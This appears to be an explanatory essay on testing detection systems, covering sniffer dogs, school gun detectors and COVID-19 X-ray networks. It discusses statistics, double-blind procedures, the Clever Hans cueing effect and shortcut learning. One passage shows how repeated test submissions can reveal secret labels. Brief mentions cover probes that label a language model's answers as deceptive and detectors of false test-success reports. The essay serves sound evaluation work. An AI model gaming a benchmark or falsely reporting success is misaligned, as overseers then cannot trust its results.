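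Splitting the data by patient doesn't remove what the patients have in common. Suppose the hospital uses a portable machine for patients too sick to leave their beds. A network could learn to recognize the portable machine's pictures, and it would still pass on new patients from the same hospital. Examiners could expose this shortcut by testing the network at a hospital that supplied no training data and uses its machines differently. A gun detector needs the same test at schools whose cameras, lighting and uniforms are new to it. The examiners should report each site separately, because detection rates of 95%, 94% and 60% at three schools average 83%, which doesn't describe any of them well.

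They also have to check the labels. People usually label images by looking at them, and they make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images labeled gun-free actually contain a gun. A perfect detector would alert on those 10 and get a false-alert rate of 1%, while a detector that missed them all could get 0%.

A fair check of the labels uses a random sample of all the images, and the people who relabel them shouldn't see the detector's output. Rechecking only the images on which the detector and the label disagree is less work, because there are few of them, but it favors the detector. Every correction turns an apparent error into a success, and nobody checks the images where the detector and the label are both wrong.

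### How many blanks show a low false-alert rate

Suppose a detector gets through *n* blanks without a false alert. If its true false-alert rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − f)ⁿ

An examiner who wants to show that the rate is under 10% needs a run so long that a detector with a rate of 10% would rarely manage it. By convention, "rarely" means no more than 5% of the time, which gives the condition

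0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate has a 5.2% chance of staying silent on 28 blanks in a row and a 4.7% chance on 29, so the examiner needs 29 to bring the chance below 5%. A detector with a higher rate would be even less likely to pass.

This is what statisticians mean by showing something with 95% confidence. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this detector's false-alert rate is under 10%, because that chance also depends on how good such detectors usually are. If nearly all the dogs from a certain kennel give false alerts on a fifth of blanks, a run of 29 blanks without a false alert is more likely to be luck for one of them than for a dog from a better kennel.

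A run of *n* blanks with no false alerts shows a false-alert rate below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate under 1% takes 299 blanks, and showing one under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A gun detector needs the larger tests because it examines so many images that even a 1% rate would overwhelm its reviewers. If the detector gives one false alert during the test, the examiner needs 46 blanks instead of 29 to show a rate under 10%.

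The same calculation works for misses. To show a detection rate above 90%, a team would have to find 29 targets in a row. Under Standard 092, an examiner using the minimum sizes and one explosive in each hiding place can cover the six mandatory explosives with six targets. A team that finds all six has shown, with 95% confidence, only that its detection rate is above 61%, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05.

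### Passing by luck, and trying again

A team with a true detection rate of 80% falls well short of the 90% that the standards require. In a test with ten targets and a pass mark of nine, it passes if it finds all ten or misses exactly one:

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.107 + 0.268 = 0.376

So it passes 38% of the time. If it may try three times and its ability doesn't change, it has a 0.624³, or 24%, chance of failing all three, and therefore gets a certificate 76% of the time.

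The table shows how often teams of different ability would pass four tests, counting only their detection of targets.

| True detection rate | Finds 6 of 6 | Finds at least 9 of 10 | Finds at least 9 of 10 within three attempts | Finds at least 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 15% | 38% | under 1% |
| 80% | 26% | 38% | 76% | 5% |
| 90% | 53% | 74% | 98% | 62% |
| 95% | 74% | 91% | over 99% | 96% |

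The 6-of-6 column is close to the smallest test under Standard 092. Each realistic search in that test has only one or two targets, and a team has to reach 90% in each search, so a single miss means failure. A team with a true detection rate of 90%, the rate the standard requires, fails almost half the time. None of the 56 teams in the 2025 field trial would have passed, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because some should have passed if they all had a true detection rate of 90%.

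The 50-target test is much better at screening out the 80% team. It still fails 38% of teams whose true rate is exactly 90%, and a longer test wouldn't solve that, because a team whose ability is right at the pass mark will still score below it fairly often. An agency that wants its 90% teams to pass has to lower the mark or train them until they are comfortably above 90%.

The certifying bodies try to get teams to improve before they retest. The Global Forensic and Justice Center advises a team that fails its test to wait at least 30 days and train more before trying again. SWGDOG and the AAFS Standards Board both require a plan to correct the problem, but neither sets a maximum number of attempts. If the extra training improves the team, the 76% figure doesn't apply to it, but we can't tell from a pass on the second attempt alone whether the team improved or was lucky.

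Certificates would be more informative if they listed every attempt. Suppose a team finds 8 of 10 targets in its first test, 7 in its second and 9 in its third. A certificate based on the last test implies a detection rate of 90%, but the three tests together give 24 of 30, or 80%. The team might object that its early scores are out of date, and it might be right. A longer final test is the fairest way to settle this, since a team that has really improved would probably pass it.

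AI developers can retake a test far more easily. A developer who tries 20 versions of a detector on the same test images and publishes the best score has in effect taken the test 20 times. If each version has a true detection rate of 80% and their errors are independent, at least one is almost certain to find 9 of 10 targets. Versions of one network tend to make similar errors, so the effect is smaller in practice, but picking the best score still inflates the result. Someone other than the developer can prevent this by holding back a set of test images and using it only once.

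### Why forty trials can count as fourteen

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Ten searches in one building on one afternoon are not independent, because they share the weather, the examiner's habits in hiding things and often the same batch of explosive. If something about the day suits the dog, it may do well in all ten, and the examiner learns less than from ten searches on separate days. One result can also affect the next. Lazarowski and colleagues note that a handler who calls an alert and learns it was false may hesitate to call later ones.

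Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if two results from the same day are no more alike than two from different days, and 1 if all the results from a day are always the same. Suppose there are *m* trials on each day and each result has a variance of σ². The variance of the day's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

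mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the trials were independent, the variance would be mσ². Grouping multiplies this variance by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

With forty trials, ten on each of four days, and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the trials count as about 40/2.8, or 14, independent trials. If the examiner spread the same forty trials over 20 days, with two on each day, the design effect would be only 1.2 and they would count as 33. Adding more trials to the original four days would help much less, because the total could never count as more than 4/0.2, or 20, independent trials, however many the team did.

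With groups of ten and ρ = 0.2, an examiner who needs the equivalent of 29 independent blanks for the zero-error bound has to use roughly 80. The value of ρ here is an assumption. A test on a single day can't provide it, because measuring how much days differ takes several days. An agency could estimate it by recording the date and place of every scored trial over a year or so.

Clustering is often worse for AI detectors. Suppose a gun detector's test set has 1,000 frames, 50 from each of 20 videos, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 25.5, so the 1,000 frames carry about as much information as 39 independent frames. A report that gives the number of frames but not the number of videos makes the test look far more informative than it was. Hall and Wynne's experiment has a similar limitation. Their machine let them analyze about 4,000 trials, but the trials came from only four dogs. That is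 plenty of data for describing those four dogs, but it provides much less information about dogs in general.

### A test that agencies can run

Testing a dog on blanks takes less time and material than testing it on targets. An examiner could set out 36 bags, with explosives in seven and nothing in the other 29, and the search would take about seven minutes under the time limit in Standard 092. Testing 29 targets in vehicles would require 145 vehicles, because the standard allows only one target for every five. At two minutes per vehicle, the dog would be searching for almost five hours. The examiner would also need more than three kilograms of real explosives. Moving a target to a new place would save material, but the standard would then rule out the old place for further testing.

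A very long test can also train the dog. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that a dog can learn a new odor in as few as two or three exposures if rewarded for finding it. By the tenth trial with an unfamiliar mixture, the examiner may be measuring what the dog has learned during the test. Withholding the reward avoids this but can make the dog stop responding. Lazarowski and colleagues suggest using few such trials and analyzing the first one separately.

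A single test day is therefore a poor way to estimate a detection rate, however well the examiner designs it. Agencies could get a much better estimate by scoring a few trials on each of many days. The AAFS Standards Board already requires explosives teams to train for at least 16 hours a month. If an outside examiner set two of the training searches on each of 20 days, with new samples and in different places, the agency would have 40 trials, equivalent to about 33 independent ones if ρ is 0.2. The handler would have to know as little about these searches as about those in a formal test, and the agency would have to keep all the results, good and bad.

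Running another 10,000 images through an AI detector costs very little, but finding another school or hospital that will share its data, and checking the labels there, may take months. A developer with a fixed budget would usually learn more from a few hundred images at each of ten new sites than from a million more at a site it has already tested.

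## Keeping handlers and examiners from supplying the answer

A dog can pass a test without smelling any of the targets if someone in the room knows where they are and unintentionally gives the answer away. The best-known case of such cueing is the horse Clever Hans. Adding trials won't expose the problem, because the same person may give the answer away every time.

### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

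In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, correctly concluded that von Osten was using no tricks, but this didn't show that Hans could count.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by varying the conditions and presented it in 1907. He sent the spectators away and had other people ask the questions. Hans still answered correctly, so he didn't depend on secret signals from his owner. But he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when blinders kept him from seeing the questioner. He got 50 of 56 questions right (89%) when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 (6%) when he couldn't.

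The horse Hans did worse when the questioner didn't know the answer, so he wasn't calculating, and worse with blinders on, so he wasn't taking the answer from the questioner's voice. He had to be using something he could see. Pfungst noticed that questioners grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last one, and Hans stopped when they relaxed. Pfungst then played the horse himself, tapping while a person beside him concentrated on a number. He often saw the person's head jerk slightly upward at the final tap, a movement the questioners didn't know they were making.

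The method is still useful because an examiner can compare how a team does when the people present know the answer and when they don't, without knowing what the cue is. If the team does worse when nobody knows, and nothing else about the test has changed, some of its earlier success came from the people. Looking for the cue directly is much harder. Lazarowski and colleagues point out that a handler may hurry past places that seem unlikely and linger at likely ones. Even an observer behind a screen can give the answer away by falling silent or holding their breath as the dog gets close.

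### Handlers with false information

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, deliberately misled handlers. Eighteen teams that search for drugs, explosives or both each carried out eight short searches, two in each of four conditions. None of the search areas contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. In one condition, the researchers told handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. In another, they planted food or a toy to attract the dog. The third condition combined the paper with the decoy, and the fourth had neither.

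The teams gave 225 wrong alerts in 144 searches. The average number was similar in all four conditions, so the paper markers didn't increase the total. But they influenced where the alerts occurred more than the food and toys did. In the marked searches, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, and fewer of these searches ended without any alert.

*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) summarizes this experiment as showing that false alerts became more frequent when handlers believed a target was present. The share of searches with a false alert did rise, but the average number of alerts did not. The many alerts in searches with neither paper nor decoy also need another explanation. Handlers may have expected to find something because they were taking a test, or the dogs may have been prone to false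 alerts anyway.

The experiment can't show whether the dogs or the handlers made the mistakes at the paper marker. A handler who believes the paper marks a target might slow down beside it, and the dog might respond by sitting. Or the dog might only sniff there, as it did at many other spots, and the handler might report an alert. The researchers counted what handlers reported, and DeChant and colleagues note that nobody directly observed the dogs' behavior. An agency would need to know which happened, because a dog that follows its handler's movements needs different training from a handler who calls alerts too readily. Someone who knew nothing about the marker could have watched video of the dogs and recorded whether each one gave its trained response.

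### Handlers who knew how many targets there were

DeChant and colleagues gave handlers true information instead. Each team searched three areas, usually rooms of about 83 square meters. The first two contained one target each, and the third was blank. The researchers told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and one blank room, and told the other half only that there would be three searches. Twenty teams were professional, and 39 did scent detection as a sport, with dogs trained to find birch oil.

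| Share of teams that | Professional | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target in room 1 | 50% | 79% |
| Found the target in room 2 | 65% | 51% |
| Gave a false alert in room 1 | 15% | 38% |
| Gave a false alert in room 2 | 15% | 31% |
| Gave a false alert in room 3 (blank) | 40% | 51% |

Knowing the number of targets made no detectable difference to false alerts in the blank room, but it changed how the sport teams searched. Uninformed sport teams spent 69 seconds longer in that room than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at their handlers about three times as often. The professional teams showed no clear difference on either measure.

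There were too few professional teams to rule out a substantial effect on false alerts. Eight of the 20 gave a false alert in the blank room. If six of these had been in one group of ten and two in the other, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time, so even a threefold difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. It is also doubtful that the instructions changed what the handlers believed. In a survey afterwards, informed and uninformed handlers reported similar expectations of finding a target in the third room. Some may have misremembered, and DeChant and colleagues suggest that others may have suspected a trick. Eight informed sport handlers had found both targets and could have worked out that the last room was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

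The result is consistent with Lit and colleagues' findings. A handler who believes there is a scent at a particular piece of paper can steer the dog toward it or watch the dog more closely there, but a handler who knows only the total number of targets has no reason to favor any particular place.

The 40% and 51% in the table are more worrying than the comparison between the groups. They are the shares of teams that gave any false alert in the room, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10% limit in Standard 092, which concerns a rate per opportunity. But a detection team at work may search hundreds of places with no target in them, and many of these teams gave a false alert in just one such room. In the first two rooms, the sport dogs' false alerts came about 20 seconds later in the search, on average, than their correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found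 nothing after the usual time may alert in the hope of a reward. If so, an examiner who puts a target in every room will miss many of the false alerts that the same dog would give at work.

### Examiners who know the answer

In a single-blind test, the examiner knows where the targets are and the handler doesn't. Under the Standard 092 definition reproduced in NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment*, neither the handler nor the assessor in a double-blind test may know where the target is or whether there is one. *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the field trial of 56 explosives teams was single-blind. None of those teams met the standard, even though any cues from the evaluators would probably have helped them.

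In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues compared the two procedures with 14 professional and 39 sport teams and found similar accuracy. But the examiner in their "double-blind" searches knew where the target was. She turned to face a wall, and the handlers were told that she knew. The comparison therefore tested whether this examiner gave visible cues while watching, and there was no sign that she did. She was a trained researcher familiar with Clever Hans, and DeChant and colleagues caution that a less impartial judge might still give cues. They note that Pfungst himself had trouble suppressing his.

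Adele Quigley-McBride, Paola Prada-Tiedemann and Fred Helfers found a much larger difference in annual narcotics certification tests from 2012 to 2017. Their abstract, in Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing* (2026), covers 133 teams and 667 first attempts. In single-blind tests, the pass rate was 94% for vehicle searches and 100% for luggage. When neither handlers nor evaluators knew the number or location of the targets, it fell to 72% for vehicles and 88% for luggage.

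This drop is consistent with evaluators having given the answers away, but it could have other causes. A handler who doesn't know how many targets there are has to decide when to stop searching. An unfamiliar kind of test may also make handlers nervous. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that many teams passed on a second attempt and suggest that practice may easily fix some of the deficit, though some of those teams may just have been luckier the second time. Helfers also has a professional interest in the method. HITS K9's *Conducting Double Blind Exercises for K9 Team Certifications and the ORT process* advertises a class in which he draws on 15 years of running such tests.

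Dogs can do well when nobody present knows the answer. Rojas-Guevara, Prada-Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *Canine detection for biodiversity protection*, report detection rates of 95–100% in double-blind certification of Colombian police dogs that search for trafficked wildlife. There were only four dogs, and the trainers had selected them from 22 candidates, so their scores are a poor guide to how most police dogs would do. Two of them also alerted to pig hooves, a distractor, on the first day.

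Dogs that follow a particular person's trail did much worse in *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* (2026). Of 70 teams, 14 gave a correct result, which was within the range expected from guessing. The researchers invited back those 14 and six whose inconclusive searches had come near the right trail. Three of these 20 teams found the trail in the second round, and none of the five teams in the third round did. Retesting the best teams was a sensible way to look for a skilled minority that the average might have hidden. But the study had no single-blind comparison, so we can't tell whether these teams had previously relied on cues from people who knew the trail.

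### A double-blind procedure

A guideline summarized by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, requires that nobody at the test site know the details of the search. It also recommends including a search with no target.

1. A person who will stay away from the search, here called the setter, draws the number of targets at random, with zero as one possibility, and then draws their locations. Pest Management Professional's *The benefits of randomized double blind testing for detector dogs* recommends choosing both at random for every test. Otherwise handlers may learn an examiner's favorite hiding places.
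2. The setter puts out the targets, blanks and distractors, touches all the possible hiding places in the same way, and records the layout. The setter then gives the record to a scorer in another room and leaves before the team arrives.
3. The examiner tells the handler the boundaries and the time limit, and says that there may be no target. The examiner knows nothing more.
4. The handler calls each alert aloud, or declares the area clear. The examiner writes down the call, the place and the time, while a fixed camera films the whole area.
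5. Once the call is on record, the scorer checks it against the layout and sends back the result. If the agency can do without immediate rewards, the scorer waits until the search is over.
6. The setter draws a new layout before the next team arrives. An examiner who has seen the scorer confirm one team's alert would otherwise know the answer for every later team.
7. Someone who hasn't seen the layout watches the film and notes whether the dog gave its trained response at each call.

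The film helps show whether the handler misread the dog or the dog responded wrongly, which Lit and colleagues couldn't determine. If the handler called an alert when the dog only sniffed, the handler misread the dog. If the dog sat where there was no target, the dog's response was wrong, although the handler may still have prompted it.

These precautions don't have to be expensive. In *Opportunities and challenges in training volunteer wildlife detection dog-handler teams* (2026), volunteers tested dogs that search for invasive plants. A helper hid up to five plant samples in an area 25 meters square or along a path, then stayed away during the search. The team filmed the search and sent the video to a trainer to evaluate.

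### Rewarding the dog on time

Many trainers object to double-blind training. They argue that a dog learns from a reward only if it comes promptly, and that nobody can promptly reward a correct alert without knowing it is correct. HITS K9's *The Double Blind Training Trap* calls such training "shared ignorance" for this reason, but accepts double-blind testing.

The objection is sound when a dog is learning a new odor, because the instructor has to know where the odor is. A test measures what the dog has already learned, so a late or missing reward during a few searches matters less, though it still does some harm. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that a dog may lose motivation if nobody ever rewards its alerts, while rewarding every alert teaches it to give false ones. They recommend gradually leaving some correct alerts unrewarded in training, so that the dog keeps working when no reward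 comes.

Examiners can often avoid the delay as well. Becher, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability of Explosive Detection Dogs*, tested dogs in a container with several boxes. The handler stood with their back to the dog while an operator watched on video, and neither knew which box held the target. The answer was stored in software, which gave it only after the operator had entered the number of the box the dog indicated. A light in the container then turned green if the dog was right, and the handler rewarded it, or red if the dog was wrong, and the handler led it out without speaking.

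The handler also doesn't need to know the answers used in training. The instructor can hide the target, watch from a distance and tell the handler when to reward. FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* reports that handlers often knew where the explosives were during training, so they could have cued their dogs. A dog trained this way could learn to depend on the handler and fail when the handler didn't know the answer. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend routine double-blind exercises partly for this reason. An agency could run these between ordinary lessons, using a remote scorer to keep the rewards prompt.

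Sucher and colleagues interviewed handlers at two of the three sites of the explosives trial. The handlers disagreed about when evaluators should tell them about errors. Several asked for the rules on feedback before the test began, so that they could plan when to reward their dogs. An examiner can explain these rules without revealing anything about the targets.

### Labels and scores for AI detectors

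People who label the test images can introduce the detector's own answers into the reference standard if they have already seen its output. This can happen even though nobody can cue an image classifier as the questioners cued Hans.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 show a gun. The detector alerts on 80 of the guns and on 40 of the 900 gun-free images. Its true detection rate is 80%, and its false-alert rate is 4.4%. Now suppose the labelers see each result before they decide, and accept the detector's answer in half the cases where it is wrong. They label 20 of the false alerts as guns and 10 of the missed guns as gun-free. The test set now has 110 images labeled as guns, and the detector has alerted on 100 of them:

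detection rate = (80 + 20) / (90 + 20) = 100/110 = 91%

The false-alert rate falls to 20 in 890, or 2.2%. A detector that misses one gun in five has passed a 90% requirement without anyone changing it or lying about the images.

Lazarowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which observers scored the same videos of animals differently after being given different false information about them. The observers also agreed with each other most where they were most biased. A developer therefore can't use agreement among labelers to show that the labels are sound, because the labelers may all have followed the detector's output. Lazarowski and colleagues add that the risk is greater when the behavior is ambiguous and the observer has a stake in the result. Both conditions could easily apply to a researcher who labels a language model's answers as honest or deceptive after seeing the score from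 a probe they built.

Highlighting the suspected weapon may help reviewers of school gun alerts decide quickly, but it can also sway them, which makes their decisions a poor source of test labels. A developer could measure this influence by giving the same images to two groups of labelers and showing the highlighting to only one. The developer could also highlight random objects in gun-free images, much as Lit and colleagues used their paper marker, and count how many the labelers call guns.

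Developers can also learn the answers from the test score. A developer might, for example, be allowed unlimited submissions to a test of 100 images with secret labels. If the first submission scores 80, the developer can change the answer for one image from "gun" to "no gun" and submit again. The score will rise to 81 if the image has no gun and fall to 79 if it has one. After at most 100 such changes, the developer knows every label and can submit a perfect set of answers.

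Few developers would do this deliberately, but one who keeps whichever version of a network scores best on the test is also learning from it. That developer may be as sincere as von Osten, who never accepted Pfungst's explanation.

In the nearest equivalent of a double-blind test, the developer fixes the network and the alert threshold, then hands both to an outside examiner. The examiner runs the detector once on held-back images, labeled by people who haven't seen its output, and gives the developer only an overall score. Fixing the threshold beforehand matters as much as fixing the network, because a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can pick whichever value just reaches the required detection rate.

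Blinding handlers and examiners prevents them from supplying the answer, but it can't remove a shortcut that is already in the images or in the packaging around an explosive.

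## Finding out which cue the detector uses

A detector that relies on a shortcut will pass even a long, double-blind test if the shortcut accompanies the target in every trial. To find out whether it is responding to the shortcut or the target, examiners have to change its input or look inside it. Changing the input generally gives stronger evidence, but looking inside can suggest what to change.

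### A near-perfect score for COVID-19

In 2020 several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what the networks responded to, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other online sources as positive examples, and 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital as negative examples. On new patients from the same collections, the networks reached an AUC of 0.992.

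The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random example with the target than to a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If three X-rays with the disease score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair an X-ray with the disease and one without. The X-ray with the disease scores higher in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC stands for "area under the curve," and the curve plots the detection rate against the false-alert rate at every threshold. Because the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, a hospital can't use it to work out how many false alerts it will get at the threshold it chooses.

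All the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network could have scored perfectly by identifying which collection each X-ray came from, without using the lungs. The researchers' own school, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this worst-case confounding.

A detector can also score highly by relying on a cue that usually, but not always, accompanies the disease. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test X-rays show a disease, and a hospital's marker appears on 490 of those and on 10 of the others. A detector that responds only to the marker has a detection rate of 98%, a false-alert rate of 2% and an AUC of 0.98. The only images that could expose it are the 20 it gets wrong, which are the 10 with the disease but no marker and the 10 with the marker but no disease. Testing it on ten times as many images in the same proportions would give the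 same scores. As *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) points out, a headline score measures how well a model predicts, not what evidence it used. An examiner who suspects that a detector relies on the marker should look for more images like those 20 and report the results on them separately.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in one respect. The detector's score should change if they differ only in the target, and stay about the same if they differ only in a suspected shortcut.

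For a school gun detector, an examiner could film one actor in one corridor holding a replica gun or a phone, with the arm raised or at the side. Imagine that the detector gives these scores:

| | Replica gun | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Arm raised | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Arm at side | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Replacing the phone with the gun adds at most 0.07, while raising the arm adds at least 0.70, so this detector responds mainly to the raised arm. With a threshold of 0.8, it would alert on the phone in a raised hand and miss the gun at the actor's side. It would have scored perfectly on a test set in which every gun was in a raised hand and every phone was in a lowered one.

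DeGrave and colleagues tested a suspected shortcut by changing it. X-ray technicians mark the patient's left or right side with a small letter, and the style of these letters differed between the two collections. The researchers swapped the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray and measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of COVID-19 that the network assigns. For the negative image, the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so *p* went from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which only lowered *p* from over 99.9% to about 99%. The network must also have been responding to something else in the positive image, which could have been the disease or another shortcut.

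Any edit might change a network's score, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, only four of these raised the negative image's score more than the letter did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. In another experiment, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones. This raised *p* from about 0.001% to 0.8%, which is a large change in the odds but still too low to produce an alert at any ordinary threshold.

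These experiments show that the letters and shoulders influenced the networks' scores. To measure how much the networks' success depended on them, an examiner would have to repeat the swaps on many images and count the changed calls.

The target is harder to change than a letter. Nobody can add COVID-19 to a patient without changing anything else, and two X-rays taken weeks apart differ in more than the disease. The target is easier to change in text. Two versions of a conversation could contain the same report of success from the model, with a log showing that the program passed its tests in the first version and failed them in the second. A detector of false test reports should alert only on the second. For dogs, a target and its matched blank form such a pair.

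Matched pairs are the most direct evidence about a cue, but they test only the cues that somebody thought to change.

### Removing a suspected shortcut

An examiner who can't edit a cue out can sometimes set aside the examples that contain it. In pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain to let it out. A drain on an X-ray usually means somebody has already found the collapsed lung. A detector that relies on drains will do better on patients already being treated than on untreated patients, who most need an alert.

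*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) likewise reports that performance fell in two large X-ray collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. Part of such a fall could occur because patients without drains may have smaller air leaks, which are harder to see even for a detector that has never used drains. Erasing the drains from the same images would separate this effect from the detector's reliance on drains.

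Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in their own tests of MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and reports. Its AUC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. Both groups included patients with and without a collapsed lung. A detector that responded only to drains would have scored about 0.5 in each group, because either all or none of the group's images showed a drain. MedCLIP must therefore have responded to something else as well.

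The researchers still see signs of a shortcut, because the scores for positive images reached confident levels only in the network's later layers. Earlier experiments had found that pattern when the shortcut was a small part of the image, such as a red square. But the pattern also appeared in positive images without drains, so it could be how the network recognizes a collapsed lung.

The researchers' drain labels were also unreliable. For X-rays without a collapsed lung, another network had labeled whether there was a drain. When the researchers looked at five standout images, they found drains in three that were labeled as having none. An examiner who uses labels to remove a shortcut has to check them first, or some of the shortcut will remain.

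Some shortcuts affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test a collection for one such property at a time. The tests showed that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. A shortcut is therefore available in the data, but a particular detector may not use it. An examiner could check by giving all the test images the same sharpness and seeing whether the detector's score falls.

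The opposite check is to remove the target. If a detector still separates sick patients from healthy ones with the lungs covered in every image, it can succeed without them. Hall and Wynne did a similar check on dogs by running their odor machine with no odors in it. A detector that passes this check might still use a shortcut inside the lungs, such as image sharpness.

### Testing at a new site

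Moving a detector to a new hospital can break the link between the target and a shortcut, even one that nobody has identified. DeGrave and colleagues made a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, and tested each network on both datasets.

| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
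| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The Allen School reported that accuracy fell by half. More precisely, the networks in the first row lost about half of their advantage over guessing, as their score fell from 0.992 to 0.76 and guessing would score 0.5. The second row surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer shortcuts in images from a single region. But the positive X-rays there came from several hospitals and the negative ones from one, and the two collections covered different periods.

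The drop might instead have occurred because the Spanish cases were harder to detect. The online images came mostly from publications, which tend to show clear cases, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test and may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and simpler networks had the same problem.

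A good score at a new site doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals outside their training data. If hospitals in both places X-ray their sickest patients from the front, a detector can use the beam's direction in both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This estimate is rough, because an AUC doesn't divide neatly between signs of disease and shortcuts.

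These detectors probably did little harm. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely rare or nonexistent, though several hospitals had installed one such system, COVID-Net, for unclear purposes. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

Newer networks still need outside tests. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, compared six networks that sort brain scans into four classes. On the usual test set, they classified 94.5% to 95.6% of images correctly, with no statistically significant difference between any two networks. But 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. On the 773 images with neither duplicates nor shared patients, accuracy fell to between 90.3% and 91.7%. On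 1,675 images from a separate collection, it ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%.

A hospital that chose among these networks by their original scores would have been choosing almost at random. Even the network that scored 95.0% may not have relied entirely on the tumors. Almost all the tumor-free scans in the training collection came from one source, so the networks could have learned to recognize that source's images. Someone would have to check whether the outside collection had a similar imbalance.

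### Saliency maps

A saliency map colors each pixel of an image according to how much it contributed to the detector's score. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which works as follows:

1. Pick a reference image at random. Theirs were X-rays without COVID-19.
2. Blend the reference with the image under study, in random proportions.
3. Calculate how fast the score would change if one pixel of the blend became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient for that pixel.
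4. Multiply the gradient by the difference in that pixel between the studied image and the reference.
5. Repeat with many references and blends, and take the average.

In symbols, the contribution of pixel *i* in image *x* is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

where *f* is the detector's score, *x′* is the reference and *α* is a random fraction between 0 and 1. If the score is a simple sum in which a pixel has a weight of 3, and that pixel is 0.9 in the image and 0.2 on average in the references, its contribution is 3 × 0.7, or 2.1.

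The maps of the COVID-19 networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the side letters, the corners, the diaphragm and arrows that authors had drawn on published images. DeGrave and colleagues used these highlights to choose what to swap in their matched pairs. They also trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it often added or removed letters as well. The original detectors reliably put the altered images in the new class.

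A map shows only where a cue is. If the lungs are bright on the map, the detector might be responding to the disease or to the sharpness of the image in that area.

Some maps don't depend much on the detector. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and redrew the map at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change completely. Maps from some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which looked convincing because people also look at edges. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, another popular method, passed the test.

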